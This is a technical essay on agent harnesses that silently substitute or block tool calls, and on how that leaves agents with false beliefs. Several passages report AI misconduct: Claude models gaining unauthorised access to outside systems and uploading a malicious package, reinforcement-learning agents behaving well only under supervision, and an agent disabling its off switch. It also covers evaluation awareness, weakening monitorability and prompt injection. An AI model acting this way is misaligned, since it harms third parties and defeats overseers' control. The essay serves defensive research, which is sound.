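The agent has the whole conversation in its context, so it usually has more information about the user's purpose than a rule or a search does. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that uses this information and checks a call while the model is still generating it.

As the model produces the function name and arguments, Agent-C looks up any facts it needs, such as who owns an order. It then uses a logic solver to check whether adding the call to the history would break the policy. If it would, Agent-C makes the model go back and generate something else, with a penalty against repeating the violation. This repeats until the model produces a permitted call or runs out of attempts. With open models, Agent-C can redo a single argument. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic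 don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to redo the whole call.

In one test, a customer wants to return a camera, and the agent tries to open her order before checking who she is. Agent-C rejects that call, and the model generates one that identifies her first. The new call does something different from the original, but it is the step the customer needs next. LeanGuard's search changes only a call's arguments, so it could not have found this replacement. Agent-C's record is also more accurate than the record most substitutions leave, because the model generated the call that runs.

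Agent-C guarantees only that calls follow the policy, and the most likely permitted call may not be one the user wants. The permitted options can also differ widely, as another test shows. A customer returns an entire order and asks for the refund to go to her PayPal account, but the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card she already has. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to pay the PayPal account even though its instructions included the rule. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

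LeanGuard's most common repair would have sent the money to her credit card instead. Kamath and colleagues treat the request as attempted fraud, but an honest customer could easily make the same request, for instance because she has closed the card account. She might rather keep the goods than return them for a refund to that card. The gift card would also satisfy the policy, but it would be worth little to someone who never shops there again.

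Kamath and colleagues ran Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. With every model it raised compliance with the policy to 100%, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The gain was larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, on the retail tasks:

| Protection | Retail tasks completed within the policy |
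|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, which has a language model judge the agent's output | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 53.3% |

This is the best evidence so far that a harness can replace forbidden calls and leave users better off, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement method. Agent-C's rules can refer to facts in the shop's database, such as the payment method used for an order, which Kamath and colleagues say the earlier systems' rules can't express. So some of Agent-C's lead over AgentSpec probably comes from detecting violations more accurately.

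### When the task succeeds but the action was wrong

Most of these studies judge a system by whether the agent completes its tasks. A substitute can pass that test and still do the wrong thing. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found this in *Influence Is Not Authority* when they replayed recorded runs. They stopped each run just before a consequential action, such as a payment, and had a model regenerate only that action. They executed the new action and compared its immediate effect with the original's. Then they replayed the rest of the original steps and the original final answer, and applied the benchmark's usual check.

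They did this for 78 combinations of model and decision, with five repeats each. In 23 of the 78, the task passed although the new action or its effect didn't match the original. The model had called the intended tool in 22 of those 23, so checking the tool's name would not have revealed the error. This is worrying for substitution because reducing an amount or changing an account also leaves the tool's name unchanged.

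The replays probably exaggerate the problem, because they kept the later steps and the final answer from the successful run. Of 420 live runs, 13 passed the task check although the user didn't get the effect she had authorised, and 5 failed it although she did. Even 13 in 420 would matter to a company that makes thousands of payments a day. To validate a substitute, a developer has to check the final result and also compare what changed in the real system with what the user authorised.

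The live runs also show why a developer has to keep tracking the agent after the harness intervenes. Some runs used a guardrail called AttriGuard and included text, placed where the agent would read it, that conflicted with the user's request. AttriGuard blocked 13 attempts at the unauthorised action, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and the user didn't get the result in any of those nine runs.

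A harness can't reliably judge a user's intent by checking where a value came from, as the main experiment of Ahad and colleagues shows. If a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and the agent looks up the account number, the number comes from a tool even though the user chose the recipient. A harness that treats anything the user didn't type as suspect would flag that number. The experiment measured how strongly each action depended on the user's words and how strongly on outside text, a signal that some guardrails use to detect attacks.

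In all 24 matched cases, the same authorised action scored as more like an attack when a value it needed came from a tool's result instead of the request. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A harness that relied on such a score could wrongly replace Alice's real account number. It needs a record of what the user authorised, which here is a payment to Alice, wherever the account number came from.

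### A test for a good substitute

A replacement should meet four conditions. First, the policy must permit it in the state at the time it runs. LeanGuard puts even a proved repair through the ordinary check again, because another call may have used up the budget since the search.

The replacement also has to fall within the user's intent. A practical test is whether a user who knew about the rule would choose the replacement over no action and over any other permitted call the harness could make. Most people would take $500 now if they could still claim the other $400, so that refund usually passes. The one-cent refund fails because the harness could have paid $500. If users would choose differently and the request doesn't show which choice this user would make, the replacement fails for all of them.

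Third, the replacement should change nothing that the requested call would have left alone. The S3 delete marker fails this condition when the agent asked to delete only an old version of a file.

Finally, the replacement has to be safe to repeat. Once the 70-unit payment has been reduced to the 40 units left in the budget, a second request has to fail because the budget is empty.

The table applies all four conditions to replacements from this and earlier sections:

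| Requested call and replacement | Permitted? | Within the user's intent? | Free of new side effects? | Safe to repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file path, rewritten in standard form | Yes, if the rules allow the file it leads to | Yes | Yes | As safe as the original call |
| Spend 70 units; spend 40 | Yes | Only if a smaller amount is useful | Usually | Yes, if the budget counts the first 40 |
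| Refund to PayPal; refund to the original card | Yes | Only if the customer accepts the card | Yes | Yes, if the shop refunds each order once |
| Refund $900; refund one cent | Yes | No | Yes | Only with a running total |
| Delete an old file version; add a delete marker | Yes | No | No, it hides the current version | Yes for the data, but each marker complicates the undo |

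## What goes wrong when the agent believes the original call ran

Even a replacement that meets all four conditions can do harm if the agent doesn't know about it. If the harness cuts a refund from $900 to $500 but returns only "success", the agent will act as if the customer had received $900.

This is an example of belief divergence, a gap between the agent's representation of the world and the world's actual state. An agent believes it paid $900, in the loose sense used here, if its later messages and tool calls rely on that amount.

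### Following the missing $400

Suppose the agent can also call `add_note`, which writes to a ledger that the shop's staff and its other agents read. The table compares the refund in the agents' record with the amount the payment system has sent.

| Step | What happens | Refunded according to the record | Actually refunded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests `refund(900)`; the harness runs `refund(500)` and returns "success" | $900 | $500 | $400 |
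| 2 | The agent calls `add_note("Refunded $900 in full")` | $900 | $500 | $400 |
| 3 | The agent tells the customer to expect $900 and closes her account | $900 | $500 | $400 |
| 4 | The customer finds no $900 payment on her bank statement and reports it missing; a second agent reads the note and concludes that the payment failed | $0 | $500 | −$500 |
| 5 | A manager approves a replacement payment of $900 | $900 | $1,400 | −$500 |

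Step 2 probably does the most lasting damage. Until then, the error exists only in one conversation, but the note turns it into a record that other people and agents treat as evidence. The second agent has no reason to suspect that the harness changed the amount, so it can reasonably assume that a payment was lost. The $500 limit applies only to agents, so it doesn't stop the manager, and the shop overpays by $500.

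The second agent might instead trust the ledger over the customer and tell her to ask her bank, which leaves her $400 short. In both cases, the harness has enforced its policy, because no agent has refunded more than $500.

False beliefs can spread this way without any substitution. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page but hadn't taken the snapshot it needed to read the page. The agent then created two real calendar events with flight times and a "confirmed" status. Anyone who checked the calendar would have thought the trip was booked.

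With an announced substitution, the first result lists $500 as paid and $400 as remaining, so the gap is zero from the start. The agent writes "Refunded $500; $400 awaiting a manager's approval", calls `request_manager_refund(400)` and leaves the account open. Once the manager approves, the customer has her $900. If she asks about the missing money before then, the next agent can explain it from the note.

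### Feigned actions in the formal theory

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines a tool as atomic if its response r faithfully encodes the change it made to the world, from state S to state S′, or r ≡ (S → S′). In the shop, S′ contains a $500 payment, while r implies one of $900. The paper studies accidental mismatches, such as when a service completes part of a job and still returns a success code, whereas silent substitution creates the mismatch on purpose.

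Researchers found a related problem in edit automata long before language-model agents existed. An edit automaton can feign an action, which means holding it back without the program being able to tell. Ould-Slimane, Mejri and Adi, in *Using Edit Automata for Rewriting-Based Security Enforcement* (2009), warn that the program's state then lacks the effects of the feigned action. Their example is a three-line program:

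```
x := 3; y := 4
if x > 1 then inc(y)
if y > 4 then send(y)
```

The policy requires the program to send a variable's value immediately after increasing it. When the monitor intercepts `inc(y)`, it can't determine whether a `send` will follow, so it pretends to perform the increase and waits. But y is still 4, so the test y > 4 fails and the program never sends anything. The monitor has prevented a run that would have complied with the policy.

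Ould-Slimane and colleagues fix this by rewriting the program so that its later tests take the feigned actions into account. They write the effect of an action α as θ(α), so the effect of `inc(y)` is to replace y with y + 1. If h is the sequence of actions feigned so far, Θ(h) combines their effects, and the rewritten program applies it to each later condition. Here

(y > 4) Θ(inc(y)) = (y + 1 > 4)

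which is true when y is 4. The program therefore reaches the `send`, and the two actions run together. They prove that this method is both sound and transparent.

A harness can't rewrite conditions inside a language model, but it can make a similar correction to the results the model reads. A sandbox does this by showing the agent the staged version of a file. The method suits actions that will run later, but the shop's harness never pays the missing $400. If it added a simulated $400 to every refund total the agent looked up, the agent's plan would stay consistent, but the agent would lose its best chance of finding the error.

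### A model that includes results

Edit automata don't represent the results of actions. In slides from 2010, Ligatti and Reddy point out that even a program that reads an input and prints it falls outside the model. Reddy had already proposed a model in which every action returns a result, even an empty one, in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (2009). *Modeling runtime enforcement with mandatory results automata* (Dolzhenko, Ligatti and Reddy, 2015) is a journal article presenting that model.

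A mandatory results automaton sits between the program and the system that executes its actions. It has a set of events E, a set of states Q, a starting state and a transition function

δ : Q × E → Q × E

For each incoming action or result, δ gives the monitor's next state and the one event the monitor outputs. In one of Ligatti and Reddy's examples, a program calls `ls` to list files. The monitor passes the call on, receives `foo.txt` and `.hidden`, and returns only `foo.txt`.

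The silent refund has four events in this model:

| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| Action in, from the agent | `refund(900)` |
| Action out, to the payment system | `refund(500)` |
| Result in, from the payment system | $500 paid |
| Result out, to the agent | "success" |

If the monitor announced the substitution, only the last event would differ. The soundness of an edit automaton depends only on its output actions, so it is the same for both versions. With mandatory results, the shop could write a policy that accepts the run only if the last event includes the amount from the third event. A monitor that returned only "success" would then be unsound.

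The model doesn't by itself require honesty. In the `ls` example, the policy has the monitor hide a file from the program without notice. But a company can use the model to state what the agent must be told and to check the harness against that rule.

A mandatory results automaton is also more realistic about timing, because it must respond to each action before it sees the next. This makes it weaker than an edit automaton, which can collect several actions before responding. It is still stronger than a monitor that can only stop the program, since it can change both actions and results.

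### Whether agents notice altered results

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether an agent notices when its harness silently runs a different call. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard's repairs only in replays. Several similar studies alter what a tool returns instead.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on simulated tasks such as trading, booking travel and managing files. Some trials had no fault, and the rest were each set up to include one. Three kinds of fault returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In the fourth kind, the call succeeded but the agent received a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20–60%. A language model that wasn't told which trials contained faults then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

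The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported one in 26.8% of fault-free trials, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

Cutting $900 to $500 is a 44% change, which is within the range Kraishan tested. But Kraishan changed the result and left the real state correct, while the silent refund makes the real state wrong and returns exactly the result the agent expected. An agent that reads "success" has no odd value to notice, so it would probably detect the change less often than in Kraishan's tests.

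Neither telling models to check their results nor using reasoning models helped. Kraishan told one pair of models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and their detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action more often but recovered no better.

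Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested something closer to a harness that rewrites results. A proxy ran the agent's data query correctly and then changed the answer, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The proxy left the source table intact, so the agent could check it. On 118 tasks with three agent frameworks, the success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. On a smaller set of numerical tasks with one of the frameworks, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 100% to 32% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 100% to 68%.

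Agents often reached the right answer on an ordinary second attempt when the proxy altered only the first result. When the proxy kept altering results, some agents checked and still adopted the wrong answer. A harness that consistently hides its substitutions is more like the second case, because the agent's checks pass through the same software.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, compared the effects of an incomplete result and a refusal. At the same point in a task, the tool either returned part of the data without warning or explicitly denied the request. Each task offered another way to reach the answer. With partial data, the agents gave a confident wrong answer in 35.2% of runs and the right answer in 42.0%. With a denial, they gave a confident wrong answer in 16.0% of runs and the right answer in 60.5%.

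If redaction removes records without indicating that they are missing, the agent may report wrong results. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' examples, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. An instruction never to make up data reduced such errors for some faults but not for partial data, presumably because the agent didn't know anything was missing. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four models, still gave a confident wrong answer in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. More capable models may do better; the other three tested were fairly small or old by late 2026.

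With a silent dry run, the agent would have to notice that its last action changed nothing. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a test of this. An agent gets the top score if it recognises that the action had no effect and adjusts, a middle score if it adjusts without mentioning the failure, and zero if it continues as though the action had worked.

Even an explicit error doesn't always correct a false belief. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that relied on files or software modules that weren't where the agents expected. In 1,606 episodes, their command failed with an error. The agents recovered in about 70% of these episodes, after a median of three steps. In the rest, they never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed the task. A harness that silently saves a file in another folder gives the agent a similar false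 belief.

### Treating real systems as simulated

An agent can also make the opposite error and treat an action with real effects as if it had none. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

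In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, separate copies of Mythos 5 read each tool result from the incident in isolation and judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such contrary evidence only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

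Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from earlier points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might be real, but acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the reruns.

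The models' false belief that they were in a simulation only partly explains the attacks. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to that belief, but later concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In simulated versions of that test, Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

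Routine silent sandboxing might encourage agents to treat real systems as simulated, though no experiment has tested this. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a folder, the harness runs the deletion in a sandbox, and the agent later finds the real files still there. The agent might conclude that destructive commands are harmless in this environment and then issue one that the harness doesn't intercept. Training a model on records of such sessions could increase the risk.

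The comparison may not hold, because the models in these incidents had been instructed to hack a target and told that they had no internet access, while an agent in a silent sandbox gets no such information. Anthropic also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

The incidents provide better evidence for labelling individual results. A false general statement at the start of the task kept influencing the model for hundreds of actions, whereas one unambiguous line in a tool result changed what it did. A reminder of the task's limits made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A harness that sandboxes some commands and runs others for real should probably label each result as sandboxed or real.

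### Whether the agent stays unaware

Silent substitution also depends on the agent not working out what the harness is doing, and current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 using tools that examine a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

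Suspecting a test is different from noticing that one refund is too small. The agents in Kraishan's trials missed about four in ten wrong values, so a single substitution may well go unnoticed. But the harness may make dozens of substitutions in a long task, and one inconsistent account balance could reveal them, so a developer can't rely on the agent staying unaware.

The developer may not find out when an agent has noticed the substitution, either. Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning, which might show that it noticed. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

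An agent that discovers one hidden substitution may also doubt genuine results. It could repeat a payment that went through, or assume that a real payment is part of a test.

### Reading the state back

The most direct remedy is to check the real state after every write instead of trusting the response. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a tool wrapper that does part of this. For each action, a developer defines a postcondition, a test that is true only if the intended effect is complete. For an invoice, the row must exist and contain the right invoice number and amount. The check can return unknown as well as true or false, because a new record may take time to appear.

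The wrapper was tested with Gemini Flash-Lite in 300 simulated runs with faults such as timeouts and partial updates. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% and raised task success from 64% to 100%. In a separate comparison, checking without retrying worked about as well as checking and then retrying, so the benefit came mainly from the check.

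This wrapper would miss the shop's error, because it accepts a plain "success" and checks the state only after an ambiguous response. A harness that substitutes calls has to check after successes as well. The postcondition for the original refund request would be

C(S′) = [the refund exists] ∧ [its amount is $900]

which is false after a $500 payment. The wrapper would normally respond by running the action again, but a second refund request would only hit the limit. The harness should instead return the amount it found, so that the agent can correct its record before it writes the note.

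The check has to read the payment system directly, bypassing the layer that alters results. Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that compared the agent's final answer with the tool results it had received. The monitor reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was partial. A total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

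A final check is also useful just before the agent reports that it has finished. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents that had a single attempt at a computer-aided design task claimed to be done in 153 of 156 cases, but only 64.1% of those claims were correct. The study concludes that checking when the agent claims to be done helps more than further rounds of work. In the shop, the agent would look up the refund before telling the customer how much to expect.

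Later results must match the executed call too. If the refund result shows $500, the order history and the confirmation email must also show $500. If the harness changes the amount in one tool's result but not in another's, the agent has to guess which is right.

Later tool results should reflect an agent's staged changes and label them as pending. If an agent deletes a file in a sandbox, later listings should leave the file out so that the agent can continue its work, but they should also mark the deletion as pending. Otherwise, the agent may tell a colleague that the file is gone. If the operator discards the changes, the harness has to tell the agent, and somebody has to correct any messages or notes that have already left the sandbox. Likewise, if the shop paid the customer her missing $400 without correcting the note in its ledger, the next agent would be unable to explain the second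 payment.

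## Whether telling the agent weakens the protection

A notice that corrects the agent's beliefs also gives it information about the rule. After one reduced refund, the notice has revealed the $500 limit to the shop's agent, and anyone who can steer the agent or get it to repeat what it has read can learn the limit too. The agent or these people might use that information to get around the rule.

An honest agent that requested $900 because it didn't know the limit will usually ask a manager once it receives a notice explaining the rule. A compromised agent, such as one following instructions that an attacker planted in an email, may pass the notice to the attacker or use it to plan another attempt. The harness often can't distinguish the two agents, because both send `refund(900)`.

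An honest but overeager agent might also try to pay the shop's customer the missing $400 as store credit, much as Mythos 5 sometimes looked for another way to upload its package. The shop's limit should therefore cover every way of paying a customer, whether or not the agent gets a notice.

If the limit on the agent's tool calls has no gaps, knowing it is of little use to an attacker. Sapien's worst-case tests already assumed an attacker who could make any permitted call, and reading the policy would not let the attacker make any others. But a filter that recognises secrets by their format, or a classifier that scores calls as suspicious, stops only what it recognises, so knowing how it works helps an attacker find what it misses.

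The most direct evidence on notices comes from the AgentDyn experiment by Summers and colleagues, where attacks almost never succeeded even with specific explanations. But AgentDyn's attacks are planted in the material the agent reads, so the experiment is a weaker test of an attacker who studies each explanation and tries again.

### Agents that adapt during training

A system trained by reinforcement learning can learn to work around a safeguard that nobody has described to it, because it tries actions and adjusts its strategy to the rewards that follow. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites an earlier case in which an agent in training learned to fool the model that screened its actions.

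Their own paper provides a theory of when this happens. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, assumes that whatever action the agent chooses is the action that runs. A modified-action Markov decision process drops this assumption:

M̃ = (S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P_S the probability of each next state, R the reward, and γ the discount on later rewards. The new element is P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a runs in state s when the agent follows strategy π. Suppose the shop's agent requests a refund of either $500 or $900, and the harness reduces $900 to $500. Then P_A gives `refund(500)` a probability of 1 and `refund(900)` a probability of 0, however the agent mixes the two requests. P_A can also depend on the whole strategy, for example when a supervisor first tests how the agent would behave elsewhere.

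Q-learning, a common learning method, estimates the value Q of each action in each state. Its estimates settle where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here a is the executed action, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over every action a′ the agent could choose next. The equation does not include P_A. The learner credits each reward to the executed action and estimates future reward as if it will be free to take the best action at the next step. Langlois and Everitt prove that it therefore learns the strategy that would be best if nobody modified its actions. It has no incentive to avoid modification because its estimates don't account for it.

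Direct reward maximization works differently. It compares whole strategies by the total reward they earn:

π* = argmax E[Σ γᵗRₜ | π]

If the supervisor's interventions lower the reward, a strategy that avoids them scores higher. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a strategy and move toward those that score best. An agent trained this way may steer toward situations with less oversight, or change its behaviour so that it doesn't trigger an intervention.

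Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small environment where an agent chooses to do a task in simulation or for real. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor simulates its strategy and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, which gives the agent a penalty of 3. To ensure exploration, the environment reverses the agent's initial choice 10% of the time.

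They trained each learner 100 times, and each method produced the same strategy every time. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules:

| Learning method | Chosen task | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it; the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa, which accounts for interventions at later steps but not the current one | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it; the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
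| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that completed the task properly in both places would average a reward of 1.8. The agent trained with evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

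In a second environment, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, while evolution strategies disabled it. Ignoring modifications isn't always safer, though. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but drinking made its later moves partly random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it ignored this modification too, while evolution strategies avoided it.

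These results depend on the learner recording the executed action. If it instead records the action it chose, it treats the modification as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, it could learn to disable the off switch. Hiding the executed action from a learner of this kind can therefore give it an incentive to work around the safeguard.

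The proof for Q-learning also requires the learner to try every action in every state repeatedly. A harness that never runs `refund(900)` prevents that, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to a strict limit.

All of this concerns training and doesn't predict how a trained language model will respond to a notice in its context. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) distinguishes changes that an agent learns about before it settles on a strategy from changes made afterwards, and the agent can adapt only to the first kind. According to the paper, a strategy learned by reinforcement learning generally stays frozen after training. A language model's parameters are frozen too, but the notice is part of its input, so the notice can change the model's next call without further training. Whether the model then complies or looks for a way around the rule depends on the model and can't be determined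 from the decision process.

The theory becomes relevant if a company trains its next model on sessions that passed through the harness. Developers often train language models with methods that reinforce outputs that earned more reward. Those methods are probably closer to direct reward maximization than to Q-learning, though the experiments didn't include them.

### What the learner should record

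In safe reinforcement learning, a shield is a monitor that stops a learner's unsafe action before it runs and substitutes a safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that the learner doesn't need to know the shield exists, so a shield can also protect a system that has finished training.

During training, however, the designer has to decide what the learner records. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared four options. For a $900 request that the harness cut to $500, they would look like this:

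| Option | What the learner records |
|---|---|
| Requested action | `refund(900)`, with the reward that followed the $500 refund |
| Requested action with a penalty | `refund(900)`, with that reward minus a penalty |
| Executed action | `refund(500)`, with the reward that followed |
| Both | `refund(900)` with the penalty, and `refund(500)` without it |

The options were tested on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Recording the requested action with a penalty produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and outperformed the average of learners without a shield.

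Recording the executed action helped when the shield chose the closest safe action, as when the shop cuts a refund to the limit. But it hurt when the shield chose a safe action at random, perhaps because the learner then had to learn from actions it would rarely have chosen itself. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty where possible, but warn that a learner may learn to avoid the penalty without doing the task well.

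A later paper explains why recording only the requested action can fail. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the problem action aliasing. If the harness turns requests for $600, $900 and $5,000 into the same $500 refund, all three earn the same reward. The learner gets no sign that $600 was nearly right. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

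h = w ‖u − u_safe‖²

Here u is the requested action, u_safe the executed one, and w a weight the designer chooses. The $900 request is $400 over the limit and the $600 request is $100 over, so the first penalty is 16 times as large. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties clearly improved one algorithm on two balancing tasks. They slightly worsened its performance on a navigation task, where the best route ran close to the unsafe area.

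A learner that never finds out about the corrections may also come to depend on them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of three simulated robots with a filter that prevented collisions. After the filter was removed, robots trained with a standard method collided in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for robots that had learned only from executed actions. When the researchers also trained the robots to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions, there were no collisions.

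The imitation mattered even more in unfamiliar conditions. With 16 robots instead of three, robots collided in every episode under both methods without imitation, and in 7% of episodes under the full method. The ordinary training data had lacked near-collisions because the filter had prevented them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises training the part of the learner that evaluates actions on the executed action.

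These experiments involve robots and simple control tasks, so their results may not carry over to language models. But they don't support the idea that hiding the intervention makes a learner safer. A company that trains on its agents' sessions should at least keep the executed call alongside the requested one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* also proposes giving the agent more influence over what runs by letting it submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield runs the first safe one. In one of the paper's grid-world tests, only the version that ranked three actions and had no penalty found the best route. The shop's agent could similarly submit "refund $900, otherwise ask a manager, otherwise refund $500". The harness would still choose which call runs, but from options the agent had selected with the customer's wishes in mind.

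### When a refusal reveals the secret

A limit on refunds still works when everybody knows about it, but a rule that protects information may not, because the response to a forbidden question can reveal the answer.

Database researchers have studied this problem as controlled query evaluation. A component called a censor checks whether the true answer to a question, combined with what the user already knows, would reveal a secret. If it would, the database refuses to answer or lies. Biskup and Weibert assume in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* that the user knows both the list of possible secrets and how the censor works. It is sensible to assume the same of an attacker who has collected many notices.

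Their example is a database of job applicants that must not reveal that anyone has cancer, though it may reveal that someone doesn't. If the censor refuses to answer "Does this applicant have cancer?" only when the true answer is yes, a refusal reveals that the applicant has cancer. The censor therefore also has to refuse when the answer is no, even though that answer would be harmless on its own.

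If some records are incomplete, the database might also answer "I don't know". A user may be able to infer a secret even from this answer, because it reveals that the database lacks a piece of information. Biskup and Weibert add three kinds of extra refusal to prevent such inferences and prove that no secure censor of this type can use fewer.

A harness that redacts records needs the same precaution. If it writes "diagnosis hidden" only on the records of people with cancer, the notice reveals the diagnosis. It should hide the field in every record, including those where the field is empty.

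Telling the agent the rule does have a downside here. Biskup and Weibert report that censors have to withhold more when users know what is secret. Refusal has the advantage that every answer the user does get is true, which matters to a nurse choosing a medicine. Its main drawback is that the user immediately notices that the database is withholding something.

### What consistent lying costs

A lie avoids that drawback only if it stays consistent with everything else the user learns. Suppose an applicant has cancer and AIDS, and both diagnoses are secret. A user asks whether the applicant has at least one of them, and the database says yes, which doesn't reveal either diagnosis. The user then asks about cancer. A true answer reveals the cancer, but if the database says no, the user can infer from the previous answer that the applicant has AIDS.

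In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Known Policies by Combining Lying and Refusal*, Biskup and Bonatti (2002) explain that a database that lies to protect its secrets must always keep the user from concluding that at least one of them is true, even if that means lying at the first question. Lying alone can't work if the user already knows this from elsewhere. Biskup and Bonatti propose combining lies with refusals, which can distort fewer answers than using either alone.

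Safe answers can also be hard to compute. Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Foundations of secure deductive databases*, studied databases that may lie and proved that answering securely is NP-complete if the only possible answers are yes and no, so no known method is fast in every case. Biskup (2000), in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, prefers refusal to lying when users don't know which facts are secret.

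Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, still treat rejecting queries and adjusting answers as the two basic options.

A harness that falsely reports a $900 refund must also keep the other evidence consistent with that report, but it controls less of it. It can alter the order history that the agent reads, but not the customer's bank statement. An attacker posing as a customer only has to check how much money arrived to discover that the report was false.

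### Decoy results and partial notices

A decoy is a false result designed to mislead an attacker. For example, the harness could return a fake password in place of a real one and raise an alarm if anyone uses it. An attacker who gets a refusal knows that the attempt failed, but one who gets a good decoy still has to find that out. This gives the company time, and it may learn what the attacker wanted.

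It is hard to decide when to use a false result. If the harness mistakes an honest agent for a compromised one, it gives that agent false information, which the agent will pass on to a customer. Such mistakes happen. AttriGuard, for example, wrongly blocked some actions. A mistaken refusal is often only a nuisance, but a convincing false result could start a chain of errors like the one that followed the shop's false note.

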